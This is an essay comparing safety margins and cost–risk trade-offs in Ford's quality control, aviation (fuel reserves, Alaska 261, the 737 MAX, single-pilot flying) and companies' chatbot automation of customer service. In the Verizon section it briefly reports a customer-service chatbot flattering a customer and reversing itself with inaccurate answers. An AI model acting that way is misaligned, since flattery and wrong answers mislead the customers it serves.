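Ford's recent experience shows that automated checks can miss defects. On 25 June 2026, Bloomberg and Business Insider reported that Ford had turned to experienced engineers after its automated quality systems fell short (listed in OECD, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures*, 2026). Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told Bloomberg that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" (quoted in Anderson, *Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better*). CBT News reports in *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* that Ford's 900 AI cameras had missed defects that experienced engineers caught.

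Ford added 350 engineers over three years, according to Quartz (2026). GoAuto reports that it had "brought back, hired or promoted" them, so not all were former employees. Many headlines nevertheless said that Ford had rehired 350 engineers, and some accounts, including *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026), implied that they had all returned that June.

Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product once it had the design requirements. TechSpot reports that, according to Ford executives, experienced engineers had left without much of their knowledge ever being written down, so it was missing from the data that trained the AI. This resembles the missing junior loop, except that Ford was losing experts it already had.

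Ford kept using automated checks. According to The Next Web (2026), the engineers trained junior staff and improved the automated systems, and Ford set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI was a powerful tool for catching potential problems but "only as good as the people using it".

The engineers probably cost little for a company of Ford's size. If each costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million, or about $18 a vehicle on four million vehicles. Illingworth reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said falling warranty and recall costs were contributing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". The cost per vehicle can be this low because much of the engineers' work is on designs and systems rather than on each finished car, so the same work is worth more to a company that makes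 millions of vehicles than to one that makes thousands.

The engineers' share of the improvement is harder to determine because Ford changed its software tests at the same time. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 study of new cars, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. But that study counts only problems owners report in their first 90 days, and GM's faulty ignition switch took about a decade to come to light.

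## What have airlines done with their safety margins?

Ford and GM learned about many of their defects from customers. Because faults in an airliner can be fatal, regulators set limits on how likely they can be before the aircraft carries passengers. Under European and American certification rules, a failure that could destroy an aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The rules also require that no single fault can cause such a failure.

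Regulators derived this number from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs had to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

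The certification limit doesn't depend on how much a manufacturer could save by exceeding it. Suppose a crash costs $2 billion, counting the lives lost, and a cheaper part would save $10 per flight hour. By the break-even rule, the part would be worthwhile overall if it added fewer than five crashes per billion hours, but certification allows only one. For very small savings, however, certification is less strict than the break-even rule. A part that saves 20 cents per hour is worthwhile only if it adds less than one crash per 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the certification limit.

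Nobody can test for a failure rate this low, as Butler and Finelli showed, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. They also have to assume how well mechanics will maintain those parts and how quickly pilots will react. If one of these assumptions is wrong, an aircraft can meet the limit in the calculation and still be dangerous.

Separate rules set minimum standards for fuel, maintenance and crews. Airlines and manufacturers can ask regulators to relax these standards, and small savings matter most in those requests.

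### Fuel that nobody burns

An airliner carries enough fuel for the trip, plus contingency fuel for surprises such as a queue to land. It often carries extra fuel to reach another airport. It also has a reserve that crews plan never to use, enough for 45 minutes of flying in the United States and 30 minutes for jets in Europe.

Aircraft burn extra fuel to carry fuel, and Ryerson, Hansen and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Landing on empty* how much this cost one large American airline. Their summary of the work, the Kleinman Center's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?*, explains that most aircraft burn an extra pound of fuel to carry 10 pounds for 2,000 miles. The airline spent an estimated $223 million in a year carrying fuel that it didn't burn.

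Most of that fuel was there for good reasons, so Ryerson and colleagues looked for an amount the airline could do without. Their baseline was the contingency fuel that would have let 99 per cent of the previous year's flights land without touching their reserves. Three-quarters of flights carried at least 13 minutes of fuel beyond this. Carrying that excess and fuel for alternate airports that the rules did not require cost $51.7 million a year.

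The airline made about 720,000 flights a year, so the excess cost about $72 a flight. A diversion to another airport costs about $25,000, so the extra fuel pays for itself if it prevents a diversion on more than one flight in 350. Even with the 99 per cent buffer, one flight in 100 would have needed more fuel. If the excess kept three in ten of those flights from diverting, it would have paid for itself. The totals therefore don't show that dispatchers were wasting money.

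Ryerson and colleagues point out that diversions are expensive but not inherently dangerous, so up to this point the airline is trading one cost against another. They also suggest that regulators could explain how airlines might use part of the protected reserve when the smaller buffer runs out. That is riskier because it relies on one margin to justify cutting another, as the two departments did when they considered dropping the reviewer and the filter.

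Airlines can also need less fuel when their flights become more predictable. *Fueling for contingencies* (2016) found that when the standard deviation of a flight's time in the air rose by one minute, dispatchers loaded another 0.88 minutes of contingency fuel. Removing all unpredictability would save US airlines $120 million to $452 million a year on domestic flights. That isn't possible, but better air traffic control could reduce unpredictability and save some of this money without making any flight more likely to run short of fuel.

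European rules let airlines use their own data to carry less contingency fuel than the standard 5 per cent of trip fuel. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025) says that the fixed amounts "have no science behind them". An airline can instead calculate how much extra fuel its past flights needed on each route with each type of aircraft. It must record data for two years before the regulator approves this method, and continue monitoring afterwards. The contingency fuel must still cover at least five minutes of flying, and the final reserve does not change.

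The manual compares two routes on which an airline wants enough contingency fuel to cover 95 per cent of flights. The more predictable route needs 1,334 kg and the less predictable one needs 2,593 kg. A fixed percentage may therefore be too high for one route and too low for the other.

Scale helps because busy routes provide more evidence. In two years, a daily flight produces about 730 records, with about seven above the 99 per cent level, while a weekly flight produces 104, with perhaps one above it. An airline with too few flights on a route has to keep using a fixed amount.

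Airlines that want to go further can design their own scheme, but they must show it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Draft rules from EASA required the national regulator to verify the airline's existing safety performance first. When the new system was introduced in 2022, EASA's flight standards director said better data allowed smaller reserves without compromising safety, according to MRO Business Today.

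This method is weakest in unusual weather. The calculation in the manual assumes that differences between planned and actual fuel use follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A storm can delay many flights at once and close the airports they would have diverted to, so large shortfalls may be more common than the curve implies. The manual partly addresses this with a warning to crews that the statistics do not cover extreme weather on the day. The captain can always order more fuel, and the airline should neither encourage nor discourage this.

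Drees, Mueller and colleagues (2017) studied how crews handled complex technical faults and concluded that Europe's minimum fuel requirements could not guarantee fewer than one accident in 10 million flights. They recommended raising the final reserve for jets from 30 minutes to 45.

On 3 October 2025, a Ryanair Boeing 737 flying from Pisa to Prestwick landed at Manchester with 363 kg of fuel. Haynes (2026), in *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds*, reports that the aircraft had abandoned three landings because of sudden changes in the wind during Storm Amy. The final reserve should have been 1,101 kg, according to Williams (2026), in *Three landing attempts in the storm, then the mayday*. If that reserve was enough for 30 minutes of flying, the aircraft had about 10 minutes left. It had taken on extra fuel for the storm before leaving Pisa, so the airline had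 not simply cut the margin too far.

A Boeing 787 also landed with less than its final reserve after meeting similar winds at Birmingham. Birmingham and East Midlands airports later changed how they assess and communicate their capacity for diverted flights, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025). Two incidents cannot show whether reserves are generally too small. But both aircraft landed safely because they still had reserve fuel to use, which is a good reason not to cut the final reserve when reducing contingency fuel.

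### The jackscrew on flight 261

Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots lost control after the jackscrew failed. The jackscrew is a long screw that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps keep the aircraft level. The nut's threads had worn away, and nothing else could hold the stabiliser in place.

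Mechanics are supposed to grease the screw, which slows the wear, and measure how loosely it fits in the nut. Over about a decade, Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval for each job. The table is based on *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. Where the airline set an interval in months, the NTSB estimated the flight hours.

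| Year | Greasing | Wear check | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | | 5,000 hours | Original programme, approved by the regulator |
| 1987 | 500 hours | | Manufacturer recommended 600 to 900 hours |
| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (6,400 hours) | None found |
| 1991 | 1,200 hours | | None found |
| 1994 | 1,600 hours | | None found |
| 1996 | 8 months (2,550 hours) | 30 months (9,550 hours) | Manufacturer's new greasing interval; records from five aircraft |
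| After the crash | 650 hours | 2,000 hours | Ordered by the regulator |

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted both changes in 1996. The airline pointed out that its greasing interval was still shorter than the 3,600 hours the manufacturer now recommended. But the people who set that recommendation had not considered the old one of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know the recommendation had changed. The original design documents had specified 300 to 350 hours.

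The wear check was part of a larger package of maintenance that the airline wanted to do less often. To support the change, the airline gave the FAA the maintenance records of five aircraft. The review identified two other greasing jobs that had caused problems, and the airline shortened the intervals for those. The jackscrew had no significant history of problems, so its check was made less frequent along with the rest of the package, without a separate analysis.

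The NTSB objected that an absence of problems should not be enough to justify checking a critical part less often. Five aircraft are also far too few, because even if nearly half of all aircraft had a fault, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of the five did.

The check was meant to detect abnormal wear. On a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft, grit in the grease had made a nut wear 15 times as fast as expected. At the normal rate of wear, the longer interval would have looked safe. The nut was expected to lose about 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, so even in 9,550 hours it would lose less than 0.01 inches. It could stay in service with up to 0.040 inches of looseness, and the threads would not start to give way until about 0.093 inches.

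Mechanics last checked the accident aircraft in September 1997 and recorded readings of 0.040 and 0.033 inches. It flew nearly 9,000 more hours before the crash, and its next check was not due until March 2000. The manufacturer recommended a check every 7,000 or 7,200 hours. Checks at that interval would have given mechanics a chance to find the wear at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

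Greasing the screw less often and checking it for wear less often each made the other more dangerous. When mechanics greased the screw every 500 hours, missing one greasing left it ungreased for 1,000 hours. By 1996, missing one left it ungreased for about 5,100 hours, and mechanics were checking for the resulting wear about half as often as in 1985. One technician could grease the screw and sign off the work without an inspection. The access panel was so small that the technician's hand blocked the view, so they had to work mostly by feel.

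The NTSB letter does not give the amount the airline saved by greasing less often. If the job took two hours at $60 an hour, doing it every 2,550 flight hours instead of every 500 would save about 19 cents per flight hour, or $730 a year for each aircraft. If a crash cost $2 billion, the longer interval would be worthwhile only if it added less than one crash in 10 billion flight hours. Doing the whole maintenance package less often presumably saved much more, but the airline could have kept that saving and still checked the jackscrew separately.

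The crash illustrates the drift that Rasmussen described, since each interval became the starting point for the next. The NTSB concluded that the airline had not greased the jackscrew sufficiently, and that the longer intervals made a missed or poor greasing more likely to cause excessive wear. It also blamed the design, which had no backup. The designers had assumed that some of the threads would always hold, so they never considered what would happen if all of them failed.

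### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness, though Boeing, not an airline, made the main decisions. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

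A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, after false readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would save its customers money. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Southwest first ordered 150 aircraft, so Boeing would have owed it at least $150 million.

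In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, at least 120 times the payment to Southwest that it had hoped to avoid. If each death is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use to evaluate safety rules, the lives lost add another $3.5 billion. Counting only Boeing's losses, avoiding the payment was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a grounding by less than 1 in 120. This comparison is rough, because easier training helped to sell the MAX to every airline, and simulator sessions would have prevented the crashes only if they had covered this failure.

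The certification rules should have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause a crash, but their strictest limit applies only to failures that engineers classify as catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation and correct it within a few seconds, so it put the failure in a less serious category. The usual limit for a failure that regulators call major is about one in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. GM's engineers had made a similar mistake when they treated a stalling car as a nuisance.

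Boeing relied on pilots as its check on the software, but it left MCAS out of their manuals. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have provided another check, which Boeing added when it redesigned the software after the crashes.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so Boeing was partly checking its own work. The report also identified missed chances to find the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, including one at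 the company that had repaired the sensor.

Boeing and the FAA suggested the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months showed the regulations were flawed. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

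### One pilot at the controls

On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can fly while another sleeps. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other rests. Flights that now carry three pilots could then carry two.

A third pilot might cost an airline $150 per flight hour, or $1,800 on a 12-hour flight. If a crash costs $2 billion, removing that pilot would be worthwhile for everyone if it added fewer than 75 crashes per billion flight hours. To show from experience alone that the added risk was below this, airlines would need about 40 million flight hours without a crash caused by the change. A thousand long-haul aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would take ten years to fly that many.

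EASA instead asked for evidence in advance that the change would be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. It commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace centres, reported in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) have one pilot during the cruise, and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) have one pilot throughout. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then compared one-pilot and two-pilot flying in situations ranging from a routine handover to a fire.

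In one of the experiments, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. One pilot left the cockpit to rest, and the other had to deal with a passenger's worsening illness or the failure of two hydraulic systems (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The resting pilot returned about two minutes after being called, but was supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering from sleep before helping.

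Most of the lone pilots coped with the illness, but three of the nine came close to or reached the limit of their mental workload after the hydraulic failures. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a second alarm sounded. Another chose to divert to a closed airport and realised the mistake only while explaining the decision to the returning colleague. Most of the returning pilots also broke the 15-minute rule by starting to help early.

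These results show how things can go wrong, but nine crews are too few to estimate how often, and the resting pilots hadn't slept. In the other experiment, which used an Airbus A320 simulator, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest period. However, 80 per cent of those crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

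Rutten and colleagues were most concerned that the lone pilot might become ill or fall asleep. They put the chance of a sudden and complete collapse at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, as such figures usually are, it is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The autopilot could keep the aircraft flying, but something would have to detect the problem and wake the other pilot. In an earlier simulation, the pilot's colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle loss of ability. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect such problems as well as a person.

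A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before they can no longer act effectively. A pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average.

The manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already highly automated, and that better systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. Current rules provide some precedent, since they let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Longer breaks might also leave pilots better rested, though the study could not determine this. But the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of several systems their argument relied on, so the researchers could not judge how well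 those systems would work.

The saving is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit unless regulators also allow crews to work longer hours, and they found no sign of such a change. Without it, airlines would pay for new equipment and training with no expected return. Some pilots in the A350 experiment feared that, if regulators did allow longer hours, calling a colleague back early could leave the crew unable to reach their destination within the legal limit. That would give a pilot in trouble a reason to delay asking for help.

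EASA concluded that equivalent safety with smaller crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" in current cockpits. This doesn't mean that smaller crews are unsafe, and better equipment could change the conclusion. EASA's rulemaking now concentrates on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and it will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves to improve safety on those flights.

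### Who had to prove what

European airlines had to collect evidence before they could carry less contingency fuel, and manufacturers would have to do the same before one pilot could fly alone. But the regulator accepted weak arguments from Alaska Airlines and Boeing that a protection was unnecessary. Alaska Airlines relied on an absence of recorded problems, and Boeing on an untested assumption about pilots. The regulator did not ask either company for good evidence of what would happen if the protection failed.

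The fuel rules also work better because every landing shows how much fuel is left. An airline with 720,000 flights a year gets 720,000 measurements, so it can notice a series of low readings and carry more fuel before anyone is hurt. Alaska Airlines measured jackscrew wear on each aircraft once every 30 months, and it had reduced the measurements and the greasing at the same time. Removing the second pilot would have the same drawback, because it would remove both a spare and the person most likely to notice the other pilot's mistakes.

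Flight 261 and the MAX are well known only because they crashed, so they cannot show how often weak evidence leads to harm. Requiring proof of equal safety can also rule out a worthwhile change, as it would have at the online shop. But the regulator would need good estimates of very small risks to identify such a change, and it doesn't have them.

EASA's plan to try new technology with two pilots first is a sensible way to get some of that evidence. Airlines could run a system for detecting incapacitated pilots on thousands of ordinary flights and compare its warnings with what the other pilot notices. They would learn how often it raises false alarms and misses real problems, with the second pilot still there to act. Simulator tests would still be needed to find out how well a pilot performs after two hours alone.

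## What happened when companies automated customer service?

An airline needs a regulator's permission to cut a safety margin, but a company can usually replace its call centre with a chatbot without anyone's approval and find out afterwards whether customers still get the help they need. Several large companies have done this since 2024, and some have published enough figures to check against the break-even rule.

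### What a contact costs

The research firm Gartner estimated in 2019 that a contact by phone, live chat or email cost companies $8.01 on average, while one through a website or app cost about 10 cents. AI agents are priced between the two. Intercom launched a customer service chatbot called Fin in 2023 at 99 cents for each query it resolved. Salesforce launched a rival, Agentforce, in 2024 at $2 a conversation. On these figures, a company would save about $6 or $7 for each contact an AI agent handled instead of a person, so one with a million contacts a year could save $6 million or more.

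The $8 average probably overstates the saving, because the easiest queries to automate are also the ones that people answer fastest. The two prices also cover different things. Salesforce's price applied to each conversation, whether or not it solved the problem. Intercom charges only for a resolution, but it counts a resolution both when the customer says the answer helped and when the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of the customers who leave have given up.

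### Why giving up looks like success

Most companies judge a chatbot by its *containment rate*, the share of contacts that never reach a human. It is easy to measure and tracks the saving in wages. But a customer who closes the window in frustration raises the rate as much as one who got an answer, and a company can raise it further by hiding its phone number. Containment can therefore be much higher than the share of problems solved. In 2024 Gartner reported that customers fully resolved only 14 per cent of their issues through self-service.

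Suppose 1,000 customers contact a firm that pays $8 for each conversation handled by staff and $1 for each handled by a chatbot. Staff solve every problem the first time. The chatbot solves 500 problems and passes 200 customers to staff, while the other 300 leave without an answer. Its containment rate, the share of customers it does not pass to staff, is 80 per cent, although it solves only half the problems. Of the 300 who leave, 200 call back and speak to a person. The other 100 give up, and 20 of them take their business elsewhere, costing the firm $200 each in future profit.

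| | Staff only | Chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | $0 | $1,000 |
| Staff conversations on first contact | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| **Cost the firm sees at first** | **$8,000** | **$2,600** |
| Repeat calls | $0 | $1,600 |
| Lost customers | $0 | $4,000 |
| **Full cost** | **$8,000** | **$8,200** |

The firm appears to save $5,400 but loses $200. Another 80 customers give up but stay, which costs the firm nothing, though their problems remain unsolved. The result depends mostly on how many customers leave. If only ten left, the firm would save $1,800.

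A firm could discover such a loss by randomly sending some customers straight to staff and others to the chatbot, then comparing how many from each group leave over the next year. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 per cent in the share who leave, it would need about 3,800 customers in each group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two error rates. The firm already knows who has left, so nobody would have to label anything. Sending 3,800 people to staff would cost about $15,000 more than sending them to the chatbot, counting repeat calls. A firm with only 5,000 contacts a year would not have enough customers for the test.

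### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claims. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to that year's profit. Conversations took two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent.

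The chatbot held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. At that rate, $40 million a year is about $1.45 a conversation, less than a fifth of Gartner's $8. The claim about 700 agents is harder to reconcile with the other figures. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 people work about 112,000 hours a month. Either each agent used to handle nearly four chats at once, or many of the chatbot's conversations were simpler than the ones people had handled.

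Klarna's saving of $1.45 per conversation would disappear if one conversation in 69 drove away a customer worth $100 in future profit. The fall in repeat inquiries is the best sign that this did not happen, since people who don't get an answer tend to ask again. It is not conclusive, because people who give up also stop asking.

In 2025 Klarna started recruiting human agents. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered, and Finextra described Klarna as "rowing back". According to OODA Loop's summary of the argument, *Klarna CEO*, Siemiatkowski replied that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work. A spokesperson said the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna hired the new agents for a pilot, partly to replace some of the thousands of agents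 it employed through outside contractors.

Both accounts are partly right. Klarna kept the chatbot but decided that it had relied on it too heavily. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that the company had "overpivoted". On an earnings call that November, Siemiatkowski said the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The following February, Fortune (2026) reported a figure of 800 agents. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's whole workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, by not replacing people who left.

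All of these numbers come from Klarna, which went public in September 2025 and had good reason to impress investors. Even so, the chatbot has probably been worthwhile for the firm, since it still does most of the customer service work after two years. Klarna has not published the data needed to judge whether it was worthwhile for everyone, such as how many customers leave a conversation with their problem unsolved.

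### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that the jobs were not redundant.

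The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week does not seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work a total of 1,710 hours, so each call would have to take about 51 minutes to fill their time. At ten minutes a call, about nine people could handle them all. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it did not publish them.

Cutting staff also removed the bank's safety margin, so when more people called than it expected, it could rely only on overtime and managers. The bank could reverse the decision easily because it did so within weeks. A company that discovers the same mistake a year later has to recruit and train new people, who will not know what the old staff knew.

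### Verizon

Verizon, the largest American mobile network, introduced an AI assistant based on Google's Gemini models in 2025. AiNews quoted an executive who said its accuracy was "north of 90 percent" and its mistakes were minor. At 90 per cent accuracy, 27 per cent of conversations with three answers would include a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. The assistant could still be worthwhile if most mistakes delayed customers by only a minute or two. Verizon also promised that a human "Customer Champion" would handle each complex problem until it was solved.

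Dan Schulman, who became Verizon's chief executive in October 2025, went further in June 2026, when he said that AI would replace a large share of the customer care workforce, according to PhoneArena's *Verizon wants to do more of what customers hate and employees dread*. AI would handle simple tasks such as resetting passwords, and people assisted by AI would handle harder ones. By November, he thought AI could serve customers better than people in some areas, according to Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer* (2026). Verizon has not attributed all its job cuts to AI, and it ruled AI out as a reason for a round in May, Quartz (2026) reported. At about that time, however, Schulman told investors that the cost of outside support had fallen by up to 70 per cent.

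Customers have complained about the results. In *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI Has Turned Live Chat*, Sohail (2026) described a woman who used the live chat to report poor reception at home. She was told that the cause was an out-of-date address on her account. When she pointed out that somebody else's device had failed in the same place, she was congratulated on "an excellent catch" and told that the address was irrelevant after all. The story comes from one Reddit thread, and nobody has established whether a chatbot wrote the replies or an employee pasted them in.

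Another Reddit user's story, reported by PhoneArena, shows how containment can go wrong even when it keeps a customer away from staff as designed. Verizon had disconnected the customer's phone over a mistaken bill. Because of the unpaid balance, the customer could not speak to an agent by phone and had to use chat, which needed an internet connection the customer did not have. The customer eventually reached a person by pretending to have a technical fault, and the agent quickly confirmed the mistake.

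Verizon's own figures look much better. Schulman credited AI with raising customer satisfaction by 12.8 percentage points over a year, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon surprises with 55K phone net adds in Q1*. In the third quarter of 2026, Verizon reported that 0.94 per cent of its contract phone customers left each month, down from 0.98 per cent a year earlier. If bad AI service were driving many customers away, that rate should have risen.

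The chatbot could still be driving some customers away. Suppose one customer in 20 contacts Verizon each month and poor replies make one in 200 of those leave. That would add only 0.025 percentage points to the share of customers leaving each month, which other improvements could easily offset. But if each lost customer were worth $1,000 in future profit, the loss would be $5 per contact, most of what a chatbot saves. Verizon was also making many other changes at the time, and it credits its new plans and loyalty programme for the improvement. Umoh (2026), in *Inside Dan Schulman's war on the old Verizon*, reports that earlier price rises had contributed to customers leaving. Satisfaction scores have a different weakness, because customers who abandon a chat may never fill in the survey.

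The public evidence does not show whether Verizon's automation is a success. Customers would complain on Reddit whether the system failed one in a thousand of them or one in five, and company-wide figures do not isolate its effect. Verizon has more than enough customers to find out with the kind of randomised comparison described above.

### Narrow tasks and assisted staff

Bank of America's assistant, Erica, has lasted longer than any of these. The bank launched it in 2018 and announced in August 2025 that it had passed three billion interactions, at about 58 million a month. Customers use it for jobs such as finding a transaction or locking a card. Erica matches each request to an answer the bank has prepared, much as the online shop's program picks from a menu, rather than writing its own replies as a language model does. The bank's count includes alerts that Erica sends unprompted, so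 it does not measure calls avoided. But scale helps most with a fixed set of answers, because staff can check them once and Erica can use them millions of times.

Other companies give the AI to their staff instead of their customers. The best evidence on this is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support by chat for a large software company. An early version of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who did not have it yet.

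Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour, and the least skilled and experienced gained about twice that. Agents who had two months' experience and used the tool did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience and didn't use it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

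If a contact costs $8, resolving 15 per cent more issues per hour saves about $1 per contact. This is much less than the $7 that full automation appears to save, but more than the firm in the worked example gained after accounting for repeat calls and lost customers. An agent can also discard a bad suggestion before a customer sees it, so the company is already paying someone who can check the tool's output.

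The saving is probably larger with current models, since the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from 2020 and 2021. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that tools for human advisers at the cosmetics company cut the time spent on each case by 64 per cent. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens, and now the adviser types a request. If costs fell in proportion to time, an $8 contact would cost $2.88, which is close to the price of some chatbots. The 64 per cent figure is the company's own and has no comparison group, so it is much weaker evidence than the study.

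### How common are cuts and reversals?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often automation works, because a company reversing its decision makes a better story than a chatbot that works. Gartner has surveyed customer service managers more systematically. It sells research and advice to these managers, so it benefits when they are uncertain about AI, but it has no obvious interest in whether the surveys show automation succeeding or failing.

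In October 2025, 20 per cent of 321 managers had reduced their staff because of AI, while 55 per cent were handling more customers with the same number of people (Gartner, 2025). Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of organisations in the same survey expected to reduce the number of agents, and that 91 per cent of managers were under pressure from executives to introduce AI. Gartner (2026) later found that 31 per cent had made or planned layoffs because of AI by early 2027.

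*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer survey of 275 managers, which found that 21 per cent had cut staff because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7 per cent over 18 months. If each organisation counts equally, that is a reduction of about 3.5 per cent across all those surveyed. The share making cuts had barely changed in a year. But 45 per cent reported a hiring freeze and 39 per cent were moving agents to other parts of the business, so counting only explicit cuts may understate the effect.

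Gartner (2026) had predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the newer survey, 7 per cent of managers had rehired after earlier cuts and 11 per cent planned to. Gartner presents these figures as support for its prediction, but the support is limited because 7 per cent of 275 managers is about 19, the two groups may overlap, and a company that cut 100 people and rehired five would count the same as one that rehired them all.

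A company that rehires agents may still have been right to cut them. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, advises companies to wait until AI has been shown to work, and warns against a "cut fast, rehire later" trap. But waiting costs money too. Suppose keeping an agent for six more months costs $20,000, replacing one costs $10,000, and there is a one-in-three chance that the company will need the agent after all. Cutting immediately is then cheaper on average, unless poor service does more than $50,000 of damage each time an agent has to be replaced. A company that ignores the part of that damage that falls on customers will cut too early.

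The damage from a bad chatbot could last. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers, conducted in February and March 2026, in which only 27 per cent said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the other 73 per cent did avoid chatbots afterwards, each failed conversation would lose a company many future savings as well as leading to a repeat call. An early, unreliable chatbot could then make a later, better one less valuable.

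However, people don't always do what they say in surveys. In the same survey, 49 per cent said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7 per cent had used one in their latest contact. Customers may also have to try a chatbot again if it is the only way to reach the company. Gartner's analyst Eric Keller recommends offering a visible way to reach a person, which some laws may require, and limiting the chatbot to problems that it reliably solves. This would lower the containment rate, so a manager whose bonus depends on it has a reason to ignore the advice.

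### Moffatt v. Air Canada

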